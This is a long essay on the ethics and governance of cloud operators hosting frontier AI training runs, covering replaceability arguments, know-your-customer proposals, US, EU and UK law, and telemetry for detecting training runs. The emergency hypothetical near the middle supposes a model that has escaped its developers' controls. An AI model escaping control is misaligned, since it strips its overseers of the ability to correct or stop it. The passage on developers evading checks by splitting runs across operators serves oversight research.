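In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*; Glover, 2003), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Few people would accept the argument from the killer, but it is hard to refute, particularly for anyone who, like Glover, judges acts wholly or mainly by their consequences.

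Glover first deals with a similar excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has harmed one villager. If each instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, yet the villagers still go hungry. He concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person who adds to it has done a fraction of the total. Under this principle, several operators that each helped speed up a dangerous project a little could not dismiss their parts as too small to matter. But the principle doesn't address replacement, because a replacement operator supplies everything the first one withheld.

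Glover thinks it doesn't help either to ask what would happen if everybody behaved like the scientist. He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the description of an act has to include everything that affects its results. In this case, the description has to include the fact that another qualified scientist is waiting to take the job. Asking what would happen if everybody did the same then comes down to asking about the consequences of the single act.

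Glover's own reply relies on the side effects of refusing. The scientist who refuses can do more useful work elsewhere, and he can criticise weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. A refusal on principle also slightly changes what his colleagues think of such jobs. Sometimes these influences build on each other in what Glover calls a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. An operator that refuses a run can rent the cluster to somebody else, and its refusal may make other operators more cautious. Glover remarks that a gesture by someone like Bertrand Russell might have had a great effect, while most people attract no such attention. Amazon is also prominent, so its refusal could have large side effects.

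But Glover concedes that side effects don't always outweigh the reasons to take the job. If the scientist is unknown, has a large family to support and can find no other work, taking it may be the better choice. Glover also considers a more rigid alternative that he names after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live like that, but objects that others may suffer so that they can avoid doing wrong themselves.

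### Harm that no single act decides

Glover looks for differences that a replaceable person does make, but other philosophers deny that a person must make a difference to have done wrong. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejects the idea that each contributor is responsible for a fixed share of the total harm. He proposes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if leaving it out would have changed nothing. Tomlin's (2022) description of Julius Caesar's murder in *Impure non-identity problem* shows why someone might want such a principle. If five men stab a victim at once and any one wound would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, yet it would be absurd to conclude that none of them did wrong.

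According to the New Statesman, the philosopher Jeff McMahan considers Parfit's solution contentious. He asks whether causing one victim excruciating pain is really no worse than adding an undetectable amount to the pain of each of a thousand victims. A similar doubt applies to treating a company that hosts a whole training run as no more responsible than one that lent a few chips.

Applying Parfit's principle to operators raises a bigger difficulty. All five assassins stabbed Caesar, but if Oracle hosts a run that Microsoft would otherwise have hosted, only Oracle has acted, so its act isn't part of a set of hosting acts that together did the harm. One could widen the set to include every operator's standing willingness to rent to anyone who pays. The operators would then together be keeping the run possible, and all of them would have a reason to change what they do. This is plausible,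 but it means the wrong lies in a shared policy, and the remedy would be a joint refusal.

Kutz (2007) argues in *Causeless complicity* that someone can be an accomplice to a crime without having helped cause it, because in a particular case it is enough that their act could have done so. In an earlier book, *Complicity*, he based responsibility on taking part in a collective act, whether or not the individual's part affects the outcome. On that view, an operator that agrees to help train a model has joined a project with the developer, and can't excuse itself by saying that another operator would have taken the job. ASML has joined no such project with OpenAI. Kutz's view therefore favors ranking the operator above ASML in responsibility, whereas the operators' defenders rank suppliers by how much difference each makes to the outcome.

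Critics think he gives up too much. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) argues that holding someone to account for an event assumes that their acts and intentions help explain it. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* similarly keeps Parfit's idea that an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts, but gives no moral weight to mere participation.

This dispute matters less for a cloud operator than it might seem, because a company can be part of the explanation of an event that would have happened without it. If the developer trains on Oracle's cluster, any account of how the model came to exist will include Oracle, however many other clusters were available. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, insists that accomplices must contribute causally, but he still rejects the excuse of an arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. The dealer has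 committed one wrong and prevented a rival's, but in Gardner's view he can't simply subtract one from the other, because he is answerable for his own sale in a way that he isn't for his rival's. Gardner says the same about someone who lends tools to a burglar who could have managed without them.

### What a refusal can be expected to achieve

An operator rarely knows for certain that another will take its place. Suppose that a replacement is 90 per cent likely and would take three months. Refusing then gives a 10 per cent chance of preventing the run and a 90 per cent chance of delaying it by three months. To compare these outcomes, let *p* be the chance of a replacement, *V* the value of preventing the run and *D* the value of the delay:

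expected benefit of refusing = (1 − *p*) × *V* + *p* × *D*

These numbers are illustrative, including the 90 per cent. If *V* is 100 units, which already allows for the chance that the run would have done no harm, and a three-month delay is worth 2 units, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 units.

| Chance of replacement | Delay | Worth of the delay | Expected benefit of refusing |
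|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Three months | 2 | 51.0 |
| 90% | Three months | 2 | 11.8 |
| 99% | Three months | 2 | 3.0 |
| 90% | One week | 0 | 10.0 |
| 90% | Twelve months | 8 | 17.2 |
| 99% | Three months, used for safety work | 20 | 20.8 |
| 90% | Three months, while a more reckless rival catches up | −15 | −3.5 |

In the original example, 10 of the 11.8 units of benefit come from the small chance that nobody else steps in. A supplier that would probably be replaced therefore has a much weaker excuse than one that would certainly be replaced. When the chance of a replacement rises to 99 per cent, the benefit is much smaller, and about two thirds of it comes from the delay.

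The value of a three-month delay depends on how people use it. If nobody learns anything in the meantime, the same model and any harm it does simply arrive three months later. If the developer uses the time to test a safeguard, or a government uses it to examine the plans, the delay could be worth more than the small chance of preventing the model altogether. The last row of the table counts against the view that refusing is always the safe choice, because with a 90 per cent chance of replacement, a refusal does net harm once the delay is worth less than about −11.

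These benefits have to be weighed against the losses that refusing would cause. An operator might lose billions of dollars, and its customer might lose a useful model that would have been harmless. ASML has almost no chance of being replaced, so it would have far more power to prevent harm, but its refusal would also hurt every other buyer of advanced chips. The operators' defenders compare how much harm each company could prevent but leave out the losses that prevention would impose on everyone else.

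The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, but it depends partly on why the operator refuses. Microsoft may also refuse if Oracle has found evidence of danger and can share it, but will see an opportunity if Oracle refuses because it dislikes the price.

An operator can also threaten to refuse a run without actually refusing it. If it asks for an outside safety test that would take two weeks, a developer that would lose three months by moving has a good reason to agree, even if it is certain that another operator would take the run. An operator that is easier to replace can demand less, but it can still demand something unless the developer could move without losing anything.

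### The worse replacement

Some operators might say that they do more good by keeping the contract. They protect checkpoints carefully and ask difficult questions, while the company that would replace them might do neither. If they ended the contract, they would also lose any influence they had over the developer.

This can be a good argument. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a book review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust. Lepora and Goodin think that providing medical and logistical help in the Rwandan camps at the height of a cholera epidemic was justified, even though it also strengthened the soldiers. They don't deny that the aid organisations were complicit, but they think complicity was sometimes the best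 available choice and that in other cases the organisations should have stayed away.

Refusing was worth 11.8 units in the earlier calculation, so an operator should stay if its influence over the developer is worth more than that. A 15 per cent chance of persuading the developer to make the run safe is worth 15 units and would justify staying, while a 5 per cent chance would be too small. If the operator never tries to persuade the developer, its influence is worth nothing, and it has no reason to stay unless the replacement would be actively dangerous.

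Gardner adds that someone can justify a wrong by pointing to a worse one it prevented only if preventing the worse one was among their reasons for acting. He finds the arms dealer's defence so lame because the dealer wasn't selling weapons in order to keep his rivals from selling them. An operator that took the contract for the money, and thought of the worse replacement only when a journalist called, is in the same position. Motive is hard to check from outside, but conduct provides some evidence. An operator that takes its own argument seriously will have asked for particular safeguards and decided in advance what would make it leave. Under the UN Principles, a company that stays should do something similar.

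The operator may also change more than the developer does. Glover imagines a scientist who takes the weapons job in order to work as slowly as he can without being dismissed. He warns that a person who has to deceive his employer every day may find it hard to keep the dishonesty from spreading to the rest of his life. A company faces a more ordinary version of this risk. The longer it stays, the more of its revenue depends on the developer, and the easier it becomes to accept the developer's latest assurance.

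Any operator can claim that its replacement would be worse. They can't all be right, so the claim needs evidence about the particular companies that would take over.

### Blame and the duty to refuse

People who call an operator replaceable may mean that its refusal would do less good, that it is less to blame for hosting, or that it has less of a duty to refuse. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

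A refusal by a replaceable supplier will usually do less good, though this is mostly a factual matter. It may do only a little less good or hardly any at all, depending on how likely the customer is to find another supplier in that market and how long the switch would take.

Blame depends heavily on the operator's state of mind. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, separate what makes someone blameworthy from how blameworthy they are. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a low chance of being indispensable affects the second question, since it reduces the contribution without eliminating it. Blame also depends on what the operator could reasonably have expected when it acted. One operator might investigate, find that four competitors would take the run the next day, and host it on strict conditions. Another might host a similar run without asking anything and learn years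 later that competitors had been waiting. They were equally replaceable, but the careless operator deserves more blame, and what it learned afterwards is no defence.

Whether a replaceable operator has less of a duty to refuse depends on the reason for the duty. A duty to protect the public weakens as the expected benefit of refusing falls, but a duty not to take part in serious wrongdoing is the same whether or not another company would host the run. Glover's objection to Solzhenitsyn's principle is strong when staying involved would save lives, but weaker when the operator would gain only money, because refusing then does little harm to anyone else. Even an operator with little duty to refuse can ask about safeguards, set conditions and, where its contract and the law allow, warn other operators. These steps are less of a burden than refusing, and a warning could lower the chance that another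 company takes the run.

ASML is the opposite case. As a monopolist, it could prevent a great deal by refusing to sell its machines, but it is hardly to blame for a training run it has never heard of, and it has no general duty to withhold machines that mostly do good. Being irreplaceable would give it a strong duty to refuse only if it knew of a serious danger and could refuse without penalising everybody else.

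## The case that operators should act only under public rules

Both arguments so far leave the operator to decide whether a training run is too dangerous to host. A third view holds that legislatures, regulators and courts, not operators, should decide which models developers may train. On this view, an operator should keep records of who uses its clusters, report what the law requires and carry out lawful orders, including an order to stop a run.

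Banks already work roughly like this. They check who their customers are, report suspicious payments and freeze an account when a court orders it. The police and the courts then work out whether anyone has committed a crime.

### Why operators make poor judges

Few operators have the expertise to judge an unfinished model unless they also develop their own models. A public regulator might also struggle to hire people with that expertise, but it could compare models from all developers and would have no model of its own to sell.

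Customers also rely on operators not to look at their work. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes what the largest operators promise. Amazon doesn't open customers' content without their consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft says it gives no government a way around its encryption. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing, which uses hardware to stop the machine's operator from reading a customer's data and code. An operator that broke such promises whenever it felt uneasy would alarm hospitals as well as AI developers. The promises do have limits, since Amazon's terms forbid customers to use its service to promote serious harm and let it investigate suspected violations.

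An operator that competes with its customer could gain by declaring the customer's model dangerous. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and others, treats collusion as the greater concern. An operator with close ties to a developer profits from the developer's progress, so both companies have an unusually strong incentive to cooperate on false reports.

Operators are also hard to hold to account. Voters can remove a government, and a developer can challenge a government's orders in court, but the developer has little beyond its contract to protect it from an operator's private judgment. Elon Musk, for instance, has claimed a right to reclaim SpaceX's computing capacity from Anthropic. No one can count on operators to stay neutral, either. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that technology companies should act as a "Digital Switzerland" and take no government's side in cyberattacks. Five years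 later it was defending Ukrainian government networks against Russia, and SpaceX was giving Ukraine free access to its Starlink satellites. Many people approved of both decisions, but no public body made them.

### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes in detail what public rules could require of operators. Heim and his co-authors compare operators to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in cases that regulations specify. They propose four roles for operators, which would apply only to customers with enough computing power to train or serve frontier models.

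As securers, operators would protect checkpoints, training data and algorithms from theft. Many already guard their buildings and networks well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, but not determined, well-funded experts. Governments could set compulsory standards, as the United States does for data centers that hold health records or arms-related data. Developers would share the responsibility, because good security at the data center doesn't help if the developer's staff are careless with passwords.

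As record keepers, operators would store the identities of their large customers and the amount of computing each one uses, much of which they already collect for billing. Regulators could routinely receive aggregate figures and ask for details after an incident, for example to find out who trained a model that had done damage. Heim and his co-authors want legislation to specify what records operators must keep, partly because a developer that breaks the law may not keep honest ones.

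Verification is a more active role, in which an operator would compare what a developer has told the government with its own measurements. If a developer reported several small training runs but the cluster seemed to be working on one large run, the operator would ask for an explanation, as a bank does about a strange transaction, and could refer the case to the regulator. Spot checks might be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring for the rest. Operators can't yet check finer details, such as what data the developer used or which safety tests it ran, without seeing the customer's code or data.

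As enforcers, operators would withhold computing from a developer that had not notified the government of a large run or that lacked a required license. They could also slow or suspend a job during an investigation. Heim and his co-authors separate enforcement from verification because a violation an operator discovers may call for a fine rather than a shutdown, and a government may order a shutdown because of intelligence the operator has never seen. Heim and his co-authors say lawmakers would first have to write formal rules about who can use computing on this scale, create channels between operators and regulators, and settle which decisions belong to the government. Developers would need a way to appeal.

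A strict supporter of the third view would accept most of this, but not all. Heim and his co-authors also think operators could write safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce them without any law. That brings back the problem of private power, although the proposal would let governments check operators by licensing them, inspecting them without warning and protecting whistleblowers. Where a developer owns its cluster, regulators might have to inspect it themselves.

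Developers could try to evade the rules by splitting a run among several operators so that none of them sees the whole. Operators could pool information to prevent this, but sharing customers' plans with competitors raises confidentiality and antitrust problems. Developers could also move to a country with weaker rules. Heim and his co-authors therefore want an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. They suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that join, but concede that this might seriously hurt the American chip industry.

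### Know-your-customer checks

The record-keeping role builds on a 2023 paper by two of the same authors, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the know-your-customer check from banking, where firms must establish who a customer is, and sometimes what the service is for, before and during service. The US government would set a threshold of computing use and revise it as the technology changed. Above the threshold, operators would verify identities, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim thought this more precise than controlling chip sales alone, because an operator can limit how much computing it supplies and suspend access at any time.

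Microsoft went further in *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint it published in May 2023. It proposed that governments license the developers of highly capable models and the data centers that train and run them. To get a license, an operator would have to meet security and safety standards. Microsoft summarised the duties as "KY3C", meaning that companies should know their cloud, their customers and their content.

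A company that asks for regulation may expect to benefit from it. The newsletter Interconnected supported bank-style checks in 2023 but noted that Microsoft and OpenAI were promoting them, and warned that the cost of compliance would help the largest operators keep out new competitors. It thought enforcement would be practical because the United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of clouds that matter for AI, and most of the large clouds already serve banks and know their compliance rules. It was more doubtful about a threshold of computing use, arguing that a regulator would want to know if a terrorist organisation ran even a tiny job in an American company's data center.

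Checking a customer's identity matters most if the aim is to keep terrorists or hostile governments away from AI chips. But Oracle already knows who OpenAI is, so checking OpenAI's identity would not help anyone judge the danger of its next model. For judging that danger, the useful part of the scheme is the report that a very large run is under way. The size threshold for such reports also needs regular revision, because on the assumptions used earlier, a developer with a cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

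### What became law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, made parts of these proposals compulsory. It required developers to report their largest training runs, and operators of very large clusters to tell the government each cluster's location and computing power. Operators also had to identify foreign customers who trained frontier models and report them to the Commerce Department. The order did not assign anyone to check American developers' reports about themselves.

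In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the duty concerning foreign customers. It would have required operators to report a foreign customer's training run if the model might help with malicious cyber activity, along with the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. It would also have let the government make operators restrict or cut off foreign accounts, or whole countries, with a record of such activity. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the government had no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer's run on the grounds that someone might misuse the model later, and its existing powers didn't cover dangerous runs by American developers.

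President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The proposed rule also rested on an order from his first term, so the revocation didn't necessarily end it. But *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says that American operators still had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share information about them with the government. It mentions that Shenzhen University used Amazon's cloud to access Nvidia chips that US law barred from direct sale to Chinese buyers. Reuters journalists discovered this in Chinese procurement documents.

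California came closer to requiring operators to be able to stop a training run. Senate Bill 1047, which mostly concerned developers, also covered operators of large clusters. When a customer bought enough computing to train a model above the bill's threshold, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer planned to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models, but the bill didn't specify when it should do so. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The AI safety law California passed a year later puts its safety duties on developers, not on operators.

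Since then, American rule-making on cloud operators has been mainly about China. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat renting out computing power as an export. The bill would let the department license and penalise remote access to controlled chips as it already does for shipments. In mid-November the bill had yet to clear the Senate, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Without waiting for the bill to pass, Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, ABP Live reports, citing CNBC.

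The Commerce Department took another route, using its existing power over chip exports. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will support a data center giving significant computing access to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The threshold for significant access is 12 million units on the scale that export officials use for chip performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or stop.

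Under the rule, some operators abroad will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers and perhaps end service to them. The rule doesn't affect Oracle's hosting of OpenAI in Texas, because it depends on where the customer is based, not on how dangerous the model might be.

Neither the European Union nor Britain appears to have a law designed for ordering a data center to stop a dangerous training run. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can require those developers to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act gives it no matching power over the companies that host them. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations when something threatens serious damage to human welfare, and these can prohibit activities or confiscate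 property. Ministers could perhaps use them against a data center. In November 2025 the British government introduced a bill to regulate the cybersecurity of large data centers and let ministers give directions on national security grounds, but it covered threats to computer systems, not the models that developers train on them.

### Constitutional limits

Even if Congress wanted operators to look more closely at training runs, the Constitution might stop it. Lu examines two possible obstacles.

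The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A private company that searches a customer's files for its own business reasons doesn't normally violate it, but a company that searches because the government makes it may become a government agent. In cases about images of child sexual abuse, several courts have held that a duty to report images a company already knows about doesn't make it a government agent, but that a duty to search for them might. Lu thinks the proposed rule of January 2024 wouldn't have made operators government agents, because it required them to report only what they knew.

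Even a search by a government agent raises a Fourth Amendment problem only if the customer could reasonably expect privacy. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that telephone users have no such expectation for the numbers they dial, because they reveal them to the phone company, and distinguished those numbers from the content of the calls. By analogy, Lu expects the amount of computing a developer buys to be unprotected but the developer's encrypted training data to be protected. Courts haven't settled this, and the law professor Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy.

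The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, but the government can usually require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if doing so isn't too burdensome. It could therefore probably require an operator to report how many chips a customer used and for how long. An operator's opinion that a model could be used for cyberattacks is much less plainly a fact. Lu also argues that forcing an operator to write software to defeat its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock a gunman's phone, but the FBI got in by other means and the court never ruled on it. This part of Lu's analysis is more doubtful, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that merely does a job. Lu replies that encryption expresses an operator's public commitment to privacy, but nearly any company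 could say something similar about its product.

Lu recommends limiting compulsory reports to objective measurements of computing use, and admits that regulators would then learn less. This is a problem for the third view, because the size of a run is a poor guide to its danger. But her analysis also provides an argument for public rules that doesn't depend on expertise. A developer has constitutional rights when the government searches its files, but it has mainly its contract to rely on when a cloud operator does.

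### When the state is the danger

If officials can stop a training run through its host, they can also use the host to punish a developer they dislike. Banks provide a precedent. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that handled payments for businesses such as payday lenders. Critics accused the department of pressing banks to drop lawful customers, and it ended the operation in 2017.

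Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 is a more recent test. The company had insisted on limits to the government's use of its models because it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a social media post in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have applied to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the Pentagon and have agreements to host Anthropic. The government issued formal designations under two statutes in March, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). These were narrower than Hegseth's announcement because they covered contractors' use of Anthropic's products, not the supply of computing power to Anthropic.

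The courts reached different results on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The judges relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into its models, so safeguards that a cautious host might ask for counted against the developer. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

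Anthropic's hosts seem to have kept hosting it. SpaceX, itself a large military contractor, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic two months after the formal designations. The case therefore shows that a government may retaliate against a developer, but not that it can cut the developer off from its clusters. A law that let officials give orders directly to hosts would make such a cutoff much easier.

The right to go to court would only partly protect developers. The California ruling came about five months after the designation it concerned, probably longer than the whole Astra run took. Unless a judge quickly suspended the order to stop a run, a developer could win its case and still lose months of training. So a power to stop runs would need a short time limit and a very fast appeal, as well as a legal definition of danger that excludes a developer's political opinions.

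A government can often act without the host. In June 2026 a US export-control directive ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most capable models. According to Jan Karstens, a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. The government sensibly addressed the directive to Anthropic rather than its hosts, since a host that only rents out machines can't tell one user of a model from another. The directive concerned access to finished models, but the same reasoning applies to training, where the government needs the host only if the developer refuses an order to stop or has lost control of its own system.

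### What operators owe in the meantime

No measure in force in December 2026 requires an operator to check an American developer's training run for danger or to stop it on safety grounds. Operators may still have further duties before Congress acts, because the reasons against leaving judgment to them apply much more strongly to some steps than to others.

Keeping good records of large runs takes no special expertise and reveals nothing to competitors. An operator can also make sure it is able to stop a run if ordered to, and decide in advance who would check that the order is lawful. It can require the same outside safety tests of every developer, including its own AI division, and publish that requirement before any dispute arises. Requiring tests still involves some private power, but much less than a decision by one executive about one rival. An operator that says only governments should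 judge these matters would be inconsistent if it lobbied against giving them the means to do so.

The hardest case for the third view is an emergency. Suppose a developer's engineers tell the operator that the model they are training has escaped their controls and that their managers refuse to pause the training. US law already allows an operator to give the government relevant communications if the operator believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. But the authorities might take days to respond and might have no clear power to order a stop. A strict supporter of the third view would have the operator report the danger and keep the machines running, because any exception could become a pretext for an operator that wanted to hurt a competitor.

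Requiring operators to act only under public rules seems too strict. Many legal systems let a private citizen detain someone caught committing a serious crime, provided the citizen promptly hands the person over to the police. An operator could have a similarly narrow permission to pause a training run for a day or two on specific evidence of imminent danger, as long as it told the developer and the government at once and left the next decision to them.

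## What an operator can see of a training run

Permission to pause a dangerous training run is useful only if the operator has evidence of the danger. Operators learn about their customers' work from contract talks, billing records and the telemetry they collect to keep the machines running. These sources usually show who the customer is, how much computing it uses and whether it is training a model, but they show very little about what the model can do.

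### Contract talks and billing records

A developer that wants 100,000 chips has to tell the operator well in advance which chips it wants, when it wants them and how to connect them. The connections help show what the chips are for, because large-scale training needs a very fast network joining all of them, whereas serving a model can run on many separate groups of machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al.) therefore suggests looking at the customer's order as a simple first test. A customer that asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a high-bandwidth network is much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run.

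The developer often says what the cluster is for, so the operator doesn't need to infer it. Anthropic, for example, has publicly called Amazon its primary training provider. Contract talks are also the operator's best opportunity to ask about training data and safety tests, because the developer still needs the operator's agreement and no instrument will show these things later.

Once service begins, the operator records how many machines the customer uses and for how long, so that it can bill them. It usually also has the customer's name, payment details and IP addresses, and it meters the data going into and out of the cluster. Heim and his co-authors think that customers could falsify much of the identity information but would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify their chip-hours, which the operator counts itself. A customer that buys through a reseller may not appear in the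 operator's records at all.

### Calculating the size of a run

An operator can use its billing records to estimate how much computation a customer has carried out:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

A cluster always runs below its peak speed because its chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for results from other chips. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs at 40 per cent of peak. It then performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, reaching 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days and about 3.1 × 10^26 after 90 days.

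The operator knows how many chips ran and for how many seconds, but it may have to guess the share of peak speed they reached. If the true share was 30 per cent, the 90-day total would be 2.3 × 10^26, and at 50 per cent it would be 3.9 × 10^26. The peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers used, since chips calculate faster with less precise ones. Heim and his co-authors say that reaching 10^26 takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34 per cent of peak. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, the formula gives 1.6 × 10^26 for the same cluster, so they presumably assumed a lower peak or rounded generously. An estimate like this can show that a run is very large, but not whether it has just passed a legal threshold.

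The total is also an upper limit on the size of any one run. A total of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP could come from a single run, thirty smaller ones, or a mixture of training and serving. Because a developer can split a run between operators, Heim and his co-authors want each operator to watch a customer's speed as well as its total. A customer computing at 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second is fast enough to pass 10^26 FLOP within a month, and the operator can see this even if the customer leaves after two weeks and finishes the run elsewhere.

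### Telemetry

Telemetry can reduce both uncertainties. Heim and his co-authors interviewed six cloud operators between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that operators often already collect detailed measurements from their clusters to understand customers' workloads and improve the service.

Some of these measurements come from the chips. An Nvidia chip continually reports how busy it is, how much of its memory is in use, how much power it draws and how hot it is. If the operator can read these figures, it can estimate the share of peak performance instead of guessing. Steady, heavy use of tens of thousands of chips for weeks also suggests training, because demand for a finished model usually rises and falls over the day.

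Network records can show how many separate jobs a customer is running. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), written partly by engineers from Huawei's cloud business, describes a system that has been running since October 2024 on a large commercial platform for AI training. Staff know which machines each customer has rented, but the customer doesn't tell them how many jobs it is running or which machines each job uses. The system works this out from network switch records, which list the sender, receiver, size and time of each transfer.

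The system first puts any two chips that communicate into the same group, because chips working on different jobs don't need to exchange results. Chips inside one machine can also communicate over internal links that bypass the switches, so the system then merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of machines. Finally, it reconstructs the timing of the run from the burst of traffic at the end of each training step, when the chips combine their results.

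Jiang and colleagues' system found 19 training jobs from one minute of records on a cluster of 2,880 chips, and the customers confirmed the result. For a job on 1,024 chips, the reconstructed timing was within 0.3 per cent of the job's own logs. An operator with such a system could tell one large run from twenty small ones without reading the customer's data. But the researchers could check its accuracy only with customers inside their own organisation. They built it to find network faults, and didn't test whether it could tell training from serving or whether a customer could fool it.

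An operator that provides the storage can also see the size and time of each checkpoint the customer saves, even if the customer has encrypted the contents. Very roughly, a checkpoint often takes up 14 bytes per parameter, because the software saves several numbers for each. Regular writes of 14 terabytes would therefore suggest a model with about a trillion parameters.

The table shows which company would normally have each kind of information under three of the hosting arrangements. Contracts can change this.

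| Information | Large general cloud | Specialist cloud renting out whole machines | Developer leasing its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and cluster design | Operator | Operator | Split between the chips' owner and the data-center company |
| Chip-hours | Operator | Operator | Developer |
| Measurements from the chips | Operator, if it collects them | Mainly the customer | Developer |
| Traffic between machines | Operator | Operator | Developer |
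| Storage writes | Operator, if it provides the storage | Operator, if it provides the storage | Developer |
| Power draw | Operator | Operator, and the landlord for the whole building | Data-center company |
| Code, training data and test results | Customer | Customer | Developer |

SpaceX can see roughly as much of Anthropic's work as a large general cloud could, and its engineers have the experience to interpret it. With Anthropic Direct, the data-center company may have only the power meter, but even that can show whether a cluster is training or serving.

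### Telling training from serving

Training and serving both involve making predictions, but only training changes the parameters. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that calculating these changes takes about twice as much computation as making the predictions. Training on a passage of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as just processing it.

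Training and serving also differ in how their power draw varies. In training, the chips work in step, drawing a lot of power while calculating and less while communicating, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Users' requests arrive at irregular times and take different amounts of work, so the chips in a serving cluster have no such shared cycle. A serving cluster also exchanges much more data with the internet than a training cluster does.

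Heim and his co-authors propose that operators use these differences to check what customers tell them. An operator would first list the few types of cluster it offers that are large enough for frontier training. It would then run or simulate known workloads on them and record the telemetry. From these recordings it could set simple thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new recordings into categories. Finally, it would ask each large customer to declare its workload, compare the declaration with the classifier's output, and investigate if the two differed or the classification was uncertain.

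When Heim and his co-authors wrote in 2024, most of the evidence on classifying workloads came from research computers. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads had distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubted that the results would carry over to commercial clusters, because researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

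Rahman and Tajdari have since tested a classifier on a wider range of hardware. They made 1,404 runs of training, serving and other work on nine types of Nvidia chip and recorded nine basic measurements from each chip once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy and misidentified other work as training 3.06 per cent of the time. If an operator applied it to 1,000 jobs, of which ten were training, it would probably find all ten but also flag about thirty others. The operator could avoid most of these false alarms by looking only at customers with enough chips for a frontier run.

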